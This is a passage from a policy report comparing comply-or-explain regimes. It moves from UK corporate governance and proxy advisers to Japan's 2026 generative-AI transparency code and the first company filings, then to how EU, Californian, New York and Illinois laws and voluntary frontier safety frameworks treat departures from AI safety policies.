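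Investors reply, fairly, that the explanations are often poor. The 2009 RiskMetrics study for the European Commission largely supports them. It found most explanations poor, and it did not rely on one side's account. According to GUBERNA's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, RiskMetrics surveyed shareholders separately from directors' institutes and business associations, and also examined 270 companies from 18 member states.

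The 2015 study argued that investors would accept explanations more readily if a respected body monitored them. Some existing monitors covered every listed company and others only a sample, and some interviewed boards while others relied on published documents. In Sweden, the Corporate Governance Board assessed how well the code worked, while the Stockholm exchange checked individual companies in rotation. Sweden also had the best explanations in the academic studies, which gives some support to the case for monitoring, although Swedish companies differ from others in many ways besides how they are monitored.

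*The comply-or-explain principle* (Inwinkl, Josefsson and Wallman, 2015) also examined stakeholders' views on how to improve explanations. Boards often want more guidance, and 48% of those in a later survey by Mazars and ecoDa thought it would help (Forvis Mazars, *Mazars and ecoDa research highlights key corporate governance challenges*). The Swedish board was wary of guidance because it feared that companies would copy it and produce boilerplate. It was also uneasy about Sweden's high compliance rate, because a code that everyone follows may become mandatory.

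In the same survey, 59% of companies had used the option to explain. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors and their advisers have made compliance compulsory, but the companies may mostly have been explaining temporary gaps in compliance.

### How a voting policy hardens a provision

A proxy adviser publishes a policy each year listing the circumstances in which it will recommend voting against a director. Its analysts apply the policy to thousands of companies, and funds receive a recommendation for each vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have roughly 90% of the market by some estimates, according to Mondaq's *Will Curbs On Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*

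The UK Code sets a minimum size for audit and remuneration committees, but lets a company fall below it and explain why. The Legal 500's *Corporate Governance Key Updates* (2026) reports that, under its 2026 UK policy, Glass Lewis recommends voting against the chair of either committee if it has too few members.

Suppose one of the three members of a large company's audit committee resigns shortly before the annual meeting. The company explains that it is interviewing replacements, but an adviser applies its policy strictly and recommends voting against the committee's chair. Funds with 25% of the votes follow the advice and everyone else supports her, so she is re-elected. However, opposition has passed the 20% at which Provision 4 calls on the company to consult shareholders and report back to them. The board now has months of extra work, even though it used the flexibility the Code gives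 it. Next year it may appoint a fourth member in case someone else resigns, and other companies may do the same after reading the adviser's policy.

The adviser did not need to win a vote to produce this result. Mazars similarly warns that market concentration may indirectly give advisers a blocking minority and so hinder companies from tailoring their governance. An adviser's policy can also extend a standard to companies outside the code. Glass Lewis recommends votes against some directors of companies on AIM, London's junior market, if at least half the board is not independent, although the listing rule on the UK Code does not cover AIM companies.

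The provision stays flexible if the adviser's analyst can accept a good reason for the vacancy. The adviser is then reading explanations as comply or explain requires. The FRC has urged advisers and shareholders to judge explanations on their merits, according to Foot Anstey's *Latest guidance from the UK accounting watchdog*. Company secretaries doubted that this happened. One told Sanderson and colleagues that the "box tickers" were "incapable of reading the explanation and applying it". This secretary had an obvious motive to blame the advisers, and the study did not compare the advisers' recommendations with the explanations they had supposedly ignored.

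Advisers seem to affect votes. Georgeson's *ISS 2026 UK Europe policy updates* says that a negative recommendation from ISS often reduces support. In American votes on executive pay, the gap in average support between companies with favourable and unfavourable advice was 19.8 percentage points in 2026, down from 27.7 in 2021, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (2026). Some of that gap would exist without the advice, because advisers tend to oppose pay plans that investors dislike anyway.

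The main defence of proxy advisers is scale and cost. According to Mondaq, managers of diversified funds often have too few staff to analyse thousands of meetings themselves. These managers also choose whose policy to follow. Skadden's *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy* (2025) reports that most Glass Lewis clients already use custom or thematic policies instead of its standard one. A fund that instructs its adviser to oppose every chair who has served more than nine years is therefore responsible for the rigidity.

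From 2027 Glass Lewis will replace its single set of recommendations with four for each company, reflecting different types of investor, according to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. Some funds might then support a deviation that others oppose. Boards could feel freer to deviate, or could decide to satisfy the strictest of the four.

### Do investors have time to read?

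The British insurers and pension funds on which the Cadbury Committee relied owned 52% of the UK market in 1990 but just over 4% in 2020, according to *From principles to prosperity* by Britain's Institute of Directors (IoD). The IoD argues that today's large index funds hold thousands of companies and have few people to engage with them. It concludes that this has undermined the spirit of comply or explain, and that a company departing from any provision now risks angering shareholders.

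The IoD has an interest in criticising shareholders, but the change in ownership is real. It cannot be the only reason explanations are poor, though, because few were specific even between 1998 and 2004, when these institutions owned much more of the market. The FRC's latest review also shows that many boards are still willing to risk deviating.

Cost is a better excuse for small investors than for large ones. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a fund holds shares in 3,000 companies and 40% of them deviate from the code. Reading the 1,200 sets of explanations at half an hour each would take 600 hours. If all the meetings fall within 12 weeks, one person working 40 hours a week has 480 hours, so the fund would need one or two people. Checking the facts and talking to the company might take three hours each, or 3,600 hours in all, which would occupy seven or eight people. A very large manager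 could afford either, but a small pension fund with shares in as many companies could not, and would have good reason to buy advice.

Investors may have the staff to read explanations and still not read them. No survey from 2024 to 2026 seems to cover whether they do, or how many people they employ to assess explanations. ISS's 2026 survey had 253 responses, 141 of them from investors and related organisations, but it covered policy instead. According to Mondaq's *ISS STOXX Governance Announces Results Of Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey*, 64% of investors thought long service should count in judging whether an American director is independent, while 74% of the other respondents thought it should not.

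Directors who worry about the nine-year limit are right that investors are concerned about long service. But an investor with that concern can still accept a good explanation for keeping a director, as the one in the British interviews did. The survey cannot show how many investors would do so.

The best evidence so far on whether investors pay attention to explanations is indirect and comes from share prices. Mahr and colleagues' German results suggest that investors did not punish poor explanations. Arcot and Bruno's British results, which are weaker, suggest that investors overlooked good ones. No one has yet asked a fund that had just voted on a long-serving chair what reason the company gave. That would reveal more than asking investors whether they read explanations, because they would give flattering answers.

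Some large investors are changing how they read companies' explanations. JPMorgan has reportedly stopped using proxy advisers for research and voting recommendations on public companies, and will rely on its own staff, aided by AI tools. Mondaq advises companies to consider how AI models might interpret their explanations. Proxy advisers also face pressure from American regulators. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes a competition investigation into ISS and Glass Lewis and a presidential order aimed at proxy advisers, although critics object mainly to the firms' environmental and social recommendations.

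Software could cheaply read all 1,200 sets of explanations in the example and check each chair's tenure against the date of appointment, which would weaken the argument from cost. But if the fund's policy is to oppose every chair who has served more than nine years, reading the explanations more carefully will not change how it votes on those chairs.

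## Japan's comply-or-explain code for generative AI

On 25 August 2026 the Japanese government adopted a comply-or-explain code for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The code covers transparency and intellectual property, and calls on companies to outline the data and methods they used to train their models, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. It does not cover catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to build a weapon. A separate government group has proposed binding duties for those risks. Google and other companies filed their explanations in October, and these filings show how AI companies explain a refusal to comply.

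Under the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, a company may decline to follow any of the three principles if it explains why, whereas the British code allows this only for provisions. The Japanese drafters took the comply-or-explain method from stewardship codes for institutional investors.

### What the code asks for

The code covers developers, who build generative AI systems and supply them to the public, and providers, who incorporate such systems into services offered to the public. It applies to foreign companies if people in Japan can use their products. It leaves out researchers who supply nothing to the public, systems that an organisation trains on its own data for its own use, and industry-specific systems that are very unlikely to produce infringing content.

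| Principle | What the company should do | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish an outline of its models, training data, web crawlers and copyright safeguards | Nobody has to ask |
| 2 | Answer whether particular web addresses (URLs) are in its training or validation data | People in legal proceedings over their rights, or preparing for them, and their lawyers |
| 3 | Answer the same question about content that resembles something a user has generated | That user |

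Suppose an illustrator finds AI-generated images that look like hers and is preparing to sue. Under Principle 2, she gives the company the URL of her page, states her purpose and promises not to use the answer for anything else. The company should then tell her whether its crawlers covered her site's domain, or whether the domain was in data it got from others. It only has to give information it can easily look up, and does not have to reveal trade secrets or security information.

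She cannot ask whether the picture itself was in the data. If someone had copied it to another site and the company had collected it from there, a truthful "no" about her own site would mislead her.

Another gap arises when one company builds a service on another's model. Under the code, the company that adapts the model is responsible only for its own changes, on the assumption that the original developer will comply for the rest. If that developer has chosen not to comply with Principle 2, the illustrator may learn only the developer's name.

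### Filing without review

A company that accepts the code publishes a statement on its website that describes what it does under each principle and explains why it does not implement any principle it omits. As a rule, the company should review the statement every year. It also sends a form to the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat, which publishes a list of filers with links to their statements.

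According to the Cabinet Office's filing form, the secretariat checks that a company is in business and has published its statement before adding it to the list. The secretariat does not check whether the statement fits the code, and it does not answer outsiders' questions about the statement. The FRC's yearly reviews of British companies are more demanding.

A bigger difference from the British system is that no law or listing rule requires an AI company to file. Anyone can read the reasons of a company that files and declines to follow two principles, but a company that ignores the code doesn't have to give any. Some commenters on the draft code saw this as unfair to the companies that take part.

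The readers are also in a weaker position than shareholders, who can vote against a director. Rights holders can sue, block a company's crawlers or refuse to license their work, but they could already do all of this before the code existed. Users can switch to another service, but few are likely to choose a chatbot based on its copyright statement. Business customers may be more demanding, and one commenter hoped they would use the disclosures when choosing suppliers.

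The government could have given the code more force by favouring compliant companies when buying AI services. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents makers of business software, asked the government not to link the code to procurement, and the final text contains no such link.

### Which reasons count

Unlike the British listing rule, Japan's code sets a standard for at least some of the reasons companies give. The secretariat gave further interpretations at a meeting on 18 August, according to the minutes of the government's study group on intellectual property in the AI era (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2026).

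| Reason for not answering requests | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| The company has no system for answering | Only if it also says when it expects to have one |
| Answering is technically impossible | Yes, if the company gives the necessary grounds |
| The company's terms of service rule it out | No, it must explain why it has those terms |
| The answer would reveal trade secrets or security information | Yes, but the company should first consider the request in good faith |
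| Answering costs too much | Hardly, if cost is the only reason |

The rule on terms of service addresses a kind of decoupling in which a company announces that it accepts all three principles but uses its terms to exclude nearly every request. The code still requires such a company to give an explanation.

The rule against simply stating that no system exists is also useful, because it calls for a date that readers can later check. But a company can avoid giving a date by claiming that the system is impossible to build. It has a similar incentive to call an expensive task impossible, since the secretariat would accept impossibility as a reason but probably not cost. The code requires grounds for the claim but leaves readers to judge whether they are good enough, which few illustrators could do.

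Under Principle 1, everyone should also not immediately criticise a company just because it has left some items undisclosed. There is a case for this, since companies that expect criticism for any refusal may prefer to say nothing. But public criticism is one of the few penalties for a bad explanation under a voluntary code, and the request could easily discourage people from criticising poor explanations as well as good ones.

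### The secretariat's sample explanation

The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, a companion document to the code, contains the secretariat's examples of what companies might write. Nearly all illustrate compliance. The only sample explanation for not complying concerns a company that has licensed a model from another company. The licensee says it cannot name the licensor because of a confidentiality clause and because the matter is "at the core of our businesses".

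The confidentiality clause is a real reason, and a company without one could not truthfully cite it. But readers cannot see the contract, and the sample does not mention whether the company asked for permission to name its supplier, when the duty of confidentiality ends, or what a rights holder should do instead. The reference to the core of the business is weaker still, since almost any AI company could say the same of almost anything it wanted to keep private. Under the FRC's five criteria, the sample gives some background and a thin rationale, but no risks or timescale.

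A company could give a more useful explanation without naming the supplier. For example, it could write that its contract forbids it to identify the supplier until March 2028, that the supplier refused its July 2026 request for an exception, and that it will forward rights holders' questions to the supplier within ten days. Readers could test the promise to forward questions and look for the name in 2028.

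The sample explanation encourages boilerplate because a company lawyer who is unsure what the government will accept can copy it almost word for word. The secretariat has said that the examples serve as the reference form promised in the code. Okumura, a member of the study group, complained in August that there was only one sample explanation and asked for more, including some for Principles 2 and 3. The secretariat replied that adding any right away would be difficult but that it would work on publishing answers to common questions. More samples might only give companies more sentences to copy, as the Swedish governance board feared would happen in Sweden. They would help most if each contained facts that another company would have to replace with its own.

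The samples of compliance are hardly more informative. Under training data, one lists "Text, images, audio, video" and adds that the company has crawled the web. Publishing only this would count as complying with that item, though a rights holder would learn almost nothing from it. Readers could easily learn more from a specific refusal to disclose.

### What rights holders and developers wanted

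The study group first met in October 2023 and returned to the subject two years later. The government consulted on a draft code from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and received 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations, according to the Cabinet Office's summary, *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026). The total counts repeat submissions separately. The summary lists the main opinions but not how many people held each one.

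Rights holders mostly welcomed the draft but doubted that companies would follow it. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association called it an important step forward but pointed out that it had no penalties, according to The Japan News' *Japan News Media Group Submits Opinion on Draft of Code* (2026). The association wanted the government to press influential foreign companies in particular, and to legislate promptly if nothing improved.

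According to the study group's April minutes, the newspaper association said at a hearing on 21 April that some AI companies ignored the files website owners use to tell crawlers to stay away, hid the names of their crawlers or obtained articles through third parties. It said its members needed the information because without it they could not show in court what a company had used, or negotiate a licence for a use they did not know about.

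The Content Overseas Distribution Association, which fights piracy of Japanese films, comics and games, had been in talks with OpenAI about its video generator Sora 2. It compared dealing with American AI developers to a Little League team playing in the major leagues. Both associations wanted companies to say whether a particular work was in the training data, whatever its source. The final code did not go that far. In August the secretariat confirmed that Principle 2 covers the URL or similar reference that the requester supplies, not whether the data contains similar content.

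BSA accepted the aim of transparency but wanted the government to delete Principles 2 and 3. It argued that training turns billions of pieces of data into statistical parameters, so nobody can trace an output to a single URL. It also argued that Japanese copyright law already allows companies to analyse works for training, and that the code would become compulsory in practice even if the government called it voluntary. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the study group, asked whether looking up a URL was impossible or just difficult. BSA had written that models do not "necessarily" store their training data, and Okada took this to imply that some companies might be able to answer.

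Eleven Japanese AI companies objected jointly. Their representative, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA, argued in Furukawa (2026) that people already sue for copyright infringement without such disclosures and that the draft gave no good reason to go beyond the existing rules on evidence. He also thought Principle 3 had almost no use, because a user who notices that an image resembles someone else's can choose not to publish it.

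The Japan Intellectual Property Association, whose members include both technology and content companies, objected that a company will not normally volunteer information that could help a rights holder who is preparing to sue it. This is a serious weakness in Principle 2, because an AI company that answers honestly may lose a lawsuit, whereas a British board that explains why its chair has stayed too long risks a bad shareholder vote. Under the code, a company facing such a claim may consider its legal strategy when deciding how to respond. It may then prefer to publish a technical reason for refusing, and readers cannot tell whether that was the reason that mattered.

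Principle 2 might work better when the AI company is not the defendant. If the illustrator sues a person who published the images, the company has less to lose by confirming that her site was in its data. The secretariat mentioned such cases in August and added that some companies abroad had begun to disclose information without a court order.

Some commenters wanted stricter rules for explanations. One proposed that every explanation cover the company's alternative measures, its assessment of the risks, its plans for complying later and whether a third party had checked any of this. This list is close to the FRC's criteria but adds an outside check. Another commenter wanted the government to keep a service off the market until its provider had given an adequate explanation. The drafters adopted neither proposal.

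Industry got much more of what it asked for. The revised code stated explicitly that it was not legally binding, extended the protection of trade secrets to safety and security information, excluded many internal and specialised systems, and accepted technical impossibility as an explanation. The secretariat also removed a comparison with the European Union's AI Act so that the code would not seem to be more than soft law. In its comments of 20 August 2026, BSA welcomed the non-binding wording, the protection of trade secrets and the narrower scope.

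The draft would have let a company using open-source software point to the software's licence instead of disclosing the details itself. The secretariat deleted this exception after both businesses and rights holders questioned it.

### The first filings

The secretariat began accepting filings on 26 October 2026, and five companies filed that day: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions, the AI subsidiary of the telecoms group SoftBank. Kanehiro Akinai, a Japanese news editor, compared their statements in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were not among the five. The secretariat warned that later filers might take some time to appear on its list, so the first-day count does not reliably indicate how many companies will take part.

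| Company | Requests about individual URLs | Reason or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Declines | The framework does not reflect current technical reality |
| ABEJA | Declines | It does not hold the URLs from which its training data came |
| SB Intuitions | Accepts | It answers as far as it judges reasonable, given the records it keeps |

ABEJA's explanation is short, but it states a fact about the company. It also offers a partial alternative by inviting people to search some of its training datasets, which it has published. In the sentence that Akinai quotes, ABEJA does not explain why it has no record of the URLs or say whether it will keep one in future. Another part of its statement may offer a clue, because companies are meant to report under Principle 1 whether they keep training logs for a certain period. ABEJA led the 11 companies that objected to the draft, so it probably would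 not have welcomed these requests even with complete records.

SB Intuitions will say, "as far as it judges reasonable", whether a URL is in its training or validation data or the sources of that data. It has published a policy on the scope and timing of its answers and set up an online form for requests. But the condition gives it a lot of discretion. If it turned down nearly every request, it would have formally complied while giving rights holders no more than Google does, and under the code it would then owe them an explanation. Checking this would require counts of the requests it receives and the answers it gives, but companies can follow the code without publishing them.

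The list of filers contains only names and links, so Google and SB Intuitions look alike until a reader opens their statements. This matters if customers or journalists treat a place on the list as a sign of good practice. Fukui, another member of the study group, had feared in April that large foreign companies would claim to comply but in practice get by with merely formal explanations. Google instead stated that it was not implementing two of the three principles, though it is harder to judge whether its reasons are merely formal.

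### Google's three reasons

Google implements Principle 1 for its foundation models and the generative AI services it offers to the public in Japan. Akinai reports three reasons for declining the other two principles.

| Google's reason | Specific to Google? | Can outsiders check it? | Alternative | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its models do not store the original data or URLs | No | Largely, but it does not answer the question | None reported | None |
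| No mechanism exists for reliably telling outsiders whether a URL was used | Possibly | No | An opt-out for website owners, described under Principle 1 | None |
| Disclosure could reveal trade secrets or security information | No | No | None reported | None |

Google's point about storage does not address Principles 2 and 3, which concern the data a company used for training. A company can keep a record of that data whether or not the finished model contains it. Google's reason would be a good answer to someone who wanted to trace a particular image back to its source, which is how BSA had described the problem in April. One comment in the Cabinet Office's summary made much the same argument, so it is not specific to Google, though that would not matter if it addressed the principles.

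The lack of a mechanism is a more relevant reason. A company that trains on billions of pages may filter them, remove duplicates and mix in data from other suppliers. It may then be unable to say with confidence whether a particular page remained in the final training data. Google would be right not to give answers it believed to be unreliable.

But the code requires less than this. Its typical example is a request to know whether a company's crawlers covered a website's domain, and it applies only to information that the company can easily look up. Google already publishes a list of its crawlers, so it might be able to tell an illustrator that it had crawled her site, even if it could not confirm whether it had trained on a particular page. SB Intuitions' willingness to answer also suggests that at least some developers can handle such requests, although Google's datasets may be much harder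 to search.

Saying that no mechanism currently exists is also close to the kind of explanation the code treats as insufficient without a timetable. Akinai notes that Google gives technical reasons for not having a mechanism but no date for building one. Google can reply that a timetable makes no sense for something it considers technically unrealistic, and the code allows that argument if Google provides the necessary grounds. Whether the explanation is adequate therefore depends on whether "does not currently exist" means that Google cannot build the mechanism or that it has not tried. A reader would want to know whether Google records which pages went into each training run, and how long it keeps those records.

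Google offers website owners a control called Google-Extended, which lets them choose whether Google uses their content for training and certain other purposes. Some rights holders may find this more useful than an answer about one URL. However, it helps only people who control a website, and it does not show them what Google used before they opted out.

Trade secrets and security are grounds the code expressly allows. One answer to one illustrator would reveal very little, and she would have promised not to use it for other purposes. But thousands of answers together could show competitors which sources Google relies on, so the concern has some basis. Google could have made this reason more convincing by identifying the kind of information at risk and explaining why a confidential answer, or one limited to domains, would not be enough. As Akinai reports it, the reason is about as general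 as the secretariat's sample, and any developer could give it.

Google's explanation is much fuller than the empty assurances in many company reports, and it makes technical claims that an expert could dispute. But it would probably count as general under the classification that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues used for British companies, because it contains few verifiable facts about Google's own circumstances. Its opening claim also echoes the code, which gives inconsistency with technological reality as its example of a reason for declining a principle.

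Google should have completed its annual review of the statement by the autumn of 2027, and readers can then compare the two versions. If Google's tools for tracing training data improve over the year but its explanation stays the same, as most British companies' explanations did, that would suggest the lack of a mechanism was not its main reason for deviating.

### Binding duties for the most capable AI

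The secretariat told the study group in August that it would consider legislation if experience with Principles 2 and 3 showed a need for it. The government has moved faster to regulate highly capable AI. On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group published an outline of legal duties for companies that provide it, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The outline covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, as well as AI that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly.

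Under the outline, providers would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and give the government information on request. The government could recommend safety measures and then order them. A company would face a penalty only if it failed to report or disobeyed an order, not for poor precautions alone. The outline also gives a larger role to Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. The outline does not set the capability level at which the duties would begin, the size of the penalties or a date for introducing a bill.

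These duties would not let a company explain instead of reporting. The company could still argue that a recommended measure did not suit its system, but an authority could overrule it. The Principles Code has no such authority. That may be tolerable for copyright, where courts can award damages afterwards, but damages are a much poorer remedy for a terrorist attack.

The working group gave another reason for binding rules. Japan's existing AI law lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, but companies face no penalty for refusing to help. According to the outline, some businesses did not cooperate with a government survey. The outline does not name the companies or the survey, so readers cannot judge how serious the refusals were. Still, the refusals suggest that some companies will ignore even a direct government request if there is no penalty,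 which is a bad sign for a code that companies do not have to accept.

The outline would cover foreign companies if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. SB Intuitions had argued for this at a hearing on 11 November, saying that rules covering only domestic companies would put the burden on those already taking precautions. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough, and supported clear rules for the most advanced models, with government oversight. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that applied before a model's release. It wanted any duty to report incidents to focus on cases that had caused serious harm in Japan.

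The working group rejected a general law covering every risk from AI and would leave other problems to existing laws and guidelines. Copyright is presumably one of those problems, so for now a developer that does not want to disclose its training data can still publish its reasons or decline to file.

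## What AI laws and safety frameworks say about deviating

Japan's code for generative AI does not cover catastrophic risks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, address those risks mainly in safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe harm. European and American laws now regulate these frameworks. The laws require developers to give reasons mostly for changing a framework or withholding part of it, and seldom for departing from it, so none of them is a true comply-or-explain code.

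### Explaining to a regulator in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of their most capable models. It leaves the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which companies can choose to sign. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security, while Meta declined.

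A company that declines to sign the code still has to obey the Act. Under Article 55, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. Kodama and Chen also quote paragraph 95 of the Commission's guidelines, where the Commission says it expects the company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for example through a gap analysis comparing them with those in the code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

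For example, the code calls on signatories to have independent outsiders test each new model, unless it is similar to or safer than an earlier one. If a company outside the code used only its own staff, it would name the missing measure in its gap analysis, describe the in-house team and try to show that the team finds dangerous capabilities as reliably as outsiders would. If the company said only that it trusted its staff, the Commission could ask for evidence, test the model itself or order the company to take further measures. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

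This resembles comply or explain, except that an AI developer has to show that its alternative meets the same legal duty, while a British board can argue that a provision does not suit the company. South Africa's King V is a closer match because it calls for compensating measures.

The European arrangement also lets the regulator reject explanations, as Keay proposed for corporate governance. Neither Article 55 nor paragraph 95 requires the company to publish its reasons, so it can discuss trade secrets and security weaknesses frankly, but outsiders cannot check whether the Commission accepts poor explanations. The extra scrutiny may also push companies towards signing, much as strict voting policies can push boards towards compliance.

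The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to write its own safety framework, put it into practice and assess it at least every 12 months once its model is on the market. The assessment must include any instances in which the company did not follow the framework, and why. If these suggest that the company might deviate again, it must plan how to prevent that.

This is the nearest European equivalent of a British explanation, except that the reason does not excuse the departure. It may also have few readers, because signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and of every update within five business days of confirming it, but that requirement does not mention the assessment. The AI Office can use its general powers to request information, but it would have to know what to ask for.

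In a recital, the drafters recognise that a company may depart from a measure and achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and they suggest that others might then adopt its method. A recital only helps readers interpret the commitments, so a signatory could not safely rely on this one to skip a measure.

### Following one's own framework in California

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe their approach to ten topics, including identifying dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased models from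 theft. The statute sets no danger threshold or minimum amount of testing, so each developer chooses how demanding its own standard will be.

Once the company has published the framework, it must comply with it and cannot choose to explain a deviation instead. Breaking the framework can cost the company up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. A good reason for deviating might make a violation look less severe, but it is not a defence under the statute.

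A British company complies with the listing rule by explaining a deviation, but a Californian developer that announced a departure from its framework would be making an admission that the Attorney General could use against it, so it has an incentive not to disclose. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework, but the statute does not expressly require it to list the steps it skipped.

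The statute also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it followed its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. After a breach, the developer may be safest publishing as little as the law allows. Employees are one check on this because, as Kodama and Chen explain, the law protects them from retaliation if they report violations of the developer's published safety policy to the authorities.

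The penalty is small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine.

The statute does require a company to give public reasons when it changes its framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material modification. The law also sets no standard for the justification. The Attorney General could act against a company that published no justification or a false one, but would find it much harder to punish a company for an uninformative one.

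The statute comes closest to comply or explain in its rules on redaction. A developer may black out passages in the documents it must publish, but only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then publicly describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike a British board, which can choose its own reason for deviating, the developer must use one listed in the statute.

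### Stricter versions in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* covers the amendments that brought it closer to California's statute. Both laws have the same rule on justifying changes within 30 days. But New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which should make it harder to comply with general statements. A second or later violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may also add publication requirements, and could perhaps use this power to specify what a justification must contain.

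The governor of Illinois signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers must publish and follow a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them.

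Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, with "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so if a company breaks a promise in its framework, the auditor's report should include the breach and the reason for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

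This partly solves the problem of self-incrimination, because the company no longer decides whether to mention the deviation. The auditor also has a much broader task than the auditors who review British compliance statements. Even if the report explains the deviation, the company can still face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The audit has weaknesses too. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor has to report only "material" deviations and may judge a broken promise too minor to include. The developer can also redact the published report on grounds such as trade secrets, and the copy it sends to the state authorities has the same redactions. These could easily include the rationale for a deviation.

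### Voluntary promises and competitors

Frontier developers had promised to publish frameworks before any law required it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how they chose them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The commitments do not require a company to explain a breach or give anyone the authority to rule on one.

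Some developers also wrote exceptions into their frameworks that apply if a competitor is less careful. They revise these documents often, so the clauses described here, from 2024 and 2025, may have changed.

In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards in similar circumstances, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

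In a looser clause of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta included a comparison with other developers in its definition of danger, by asking whether its model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released an equally capable model, Meta's might no longer count as dangerous under that test, in which case Meta would not need an exception.

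OpenAI's clause comes closest to comply or explain because it combines a rule, an exception and a public acknowledgement. Readers could check whether a competitor had released a system, but they would have to rely largely on OpenAI's judgement that the overall risk had not increased. Since OpenAI wrote the exception into its framework, using it would not count as a deviation.

California's statute can make such promises enforceable. If a company includes a clause like OpenAI's in the framework it publishes under the statute, lowering the safeguards without the promised announcement would be a violation. A company might try to avoid this by putting modest commitments in its statutory framework and more ambitious ones in a separate document. It is unclear whether that would work, because the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating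 catastrophic risks.

### Rewriting the standard instead of deviating

The main difference between these texts and a corporate governance code lies in who controls the standard.

| Text | Who writes the standard | May a company deviate? | Who receives the reasons | Who can reject them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Corporate Governance Code | The FRC | Yes, from provisions | Shareholders and the public | Nobody formally, but shareholders can vote against directors |
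| EU AI Act, company outside the code | Lawmakers, with the code as a benchmark | From the code, but not from the Act | The Commission; no duty to publish | The Commission |
| EU code, signatory's own framework | The developer, within limits set by the code | No, but it must record departures | The AI Office gets reasons for changes; reasons for departures go in an assessment | The Commission |
| California and New York | The developer | No, but it may change the framework | The public, for changes only | Nobody formally, but the Attorney General can sue over breaches and false statements |
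| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | No, but it may change the framework | The public, for changes and, through the auditor, for material deviations | As in California, with an auditor's findings as evidence |
| Voluntary frameworks | The developer | As far as its own text allows | Whoever the developer chooses | Nobody |

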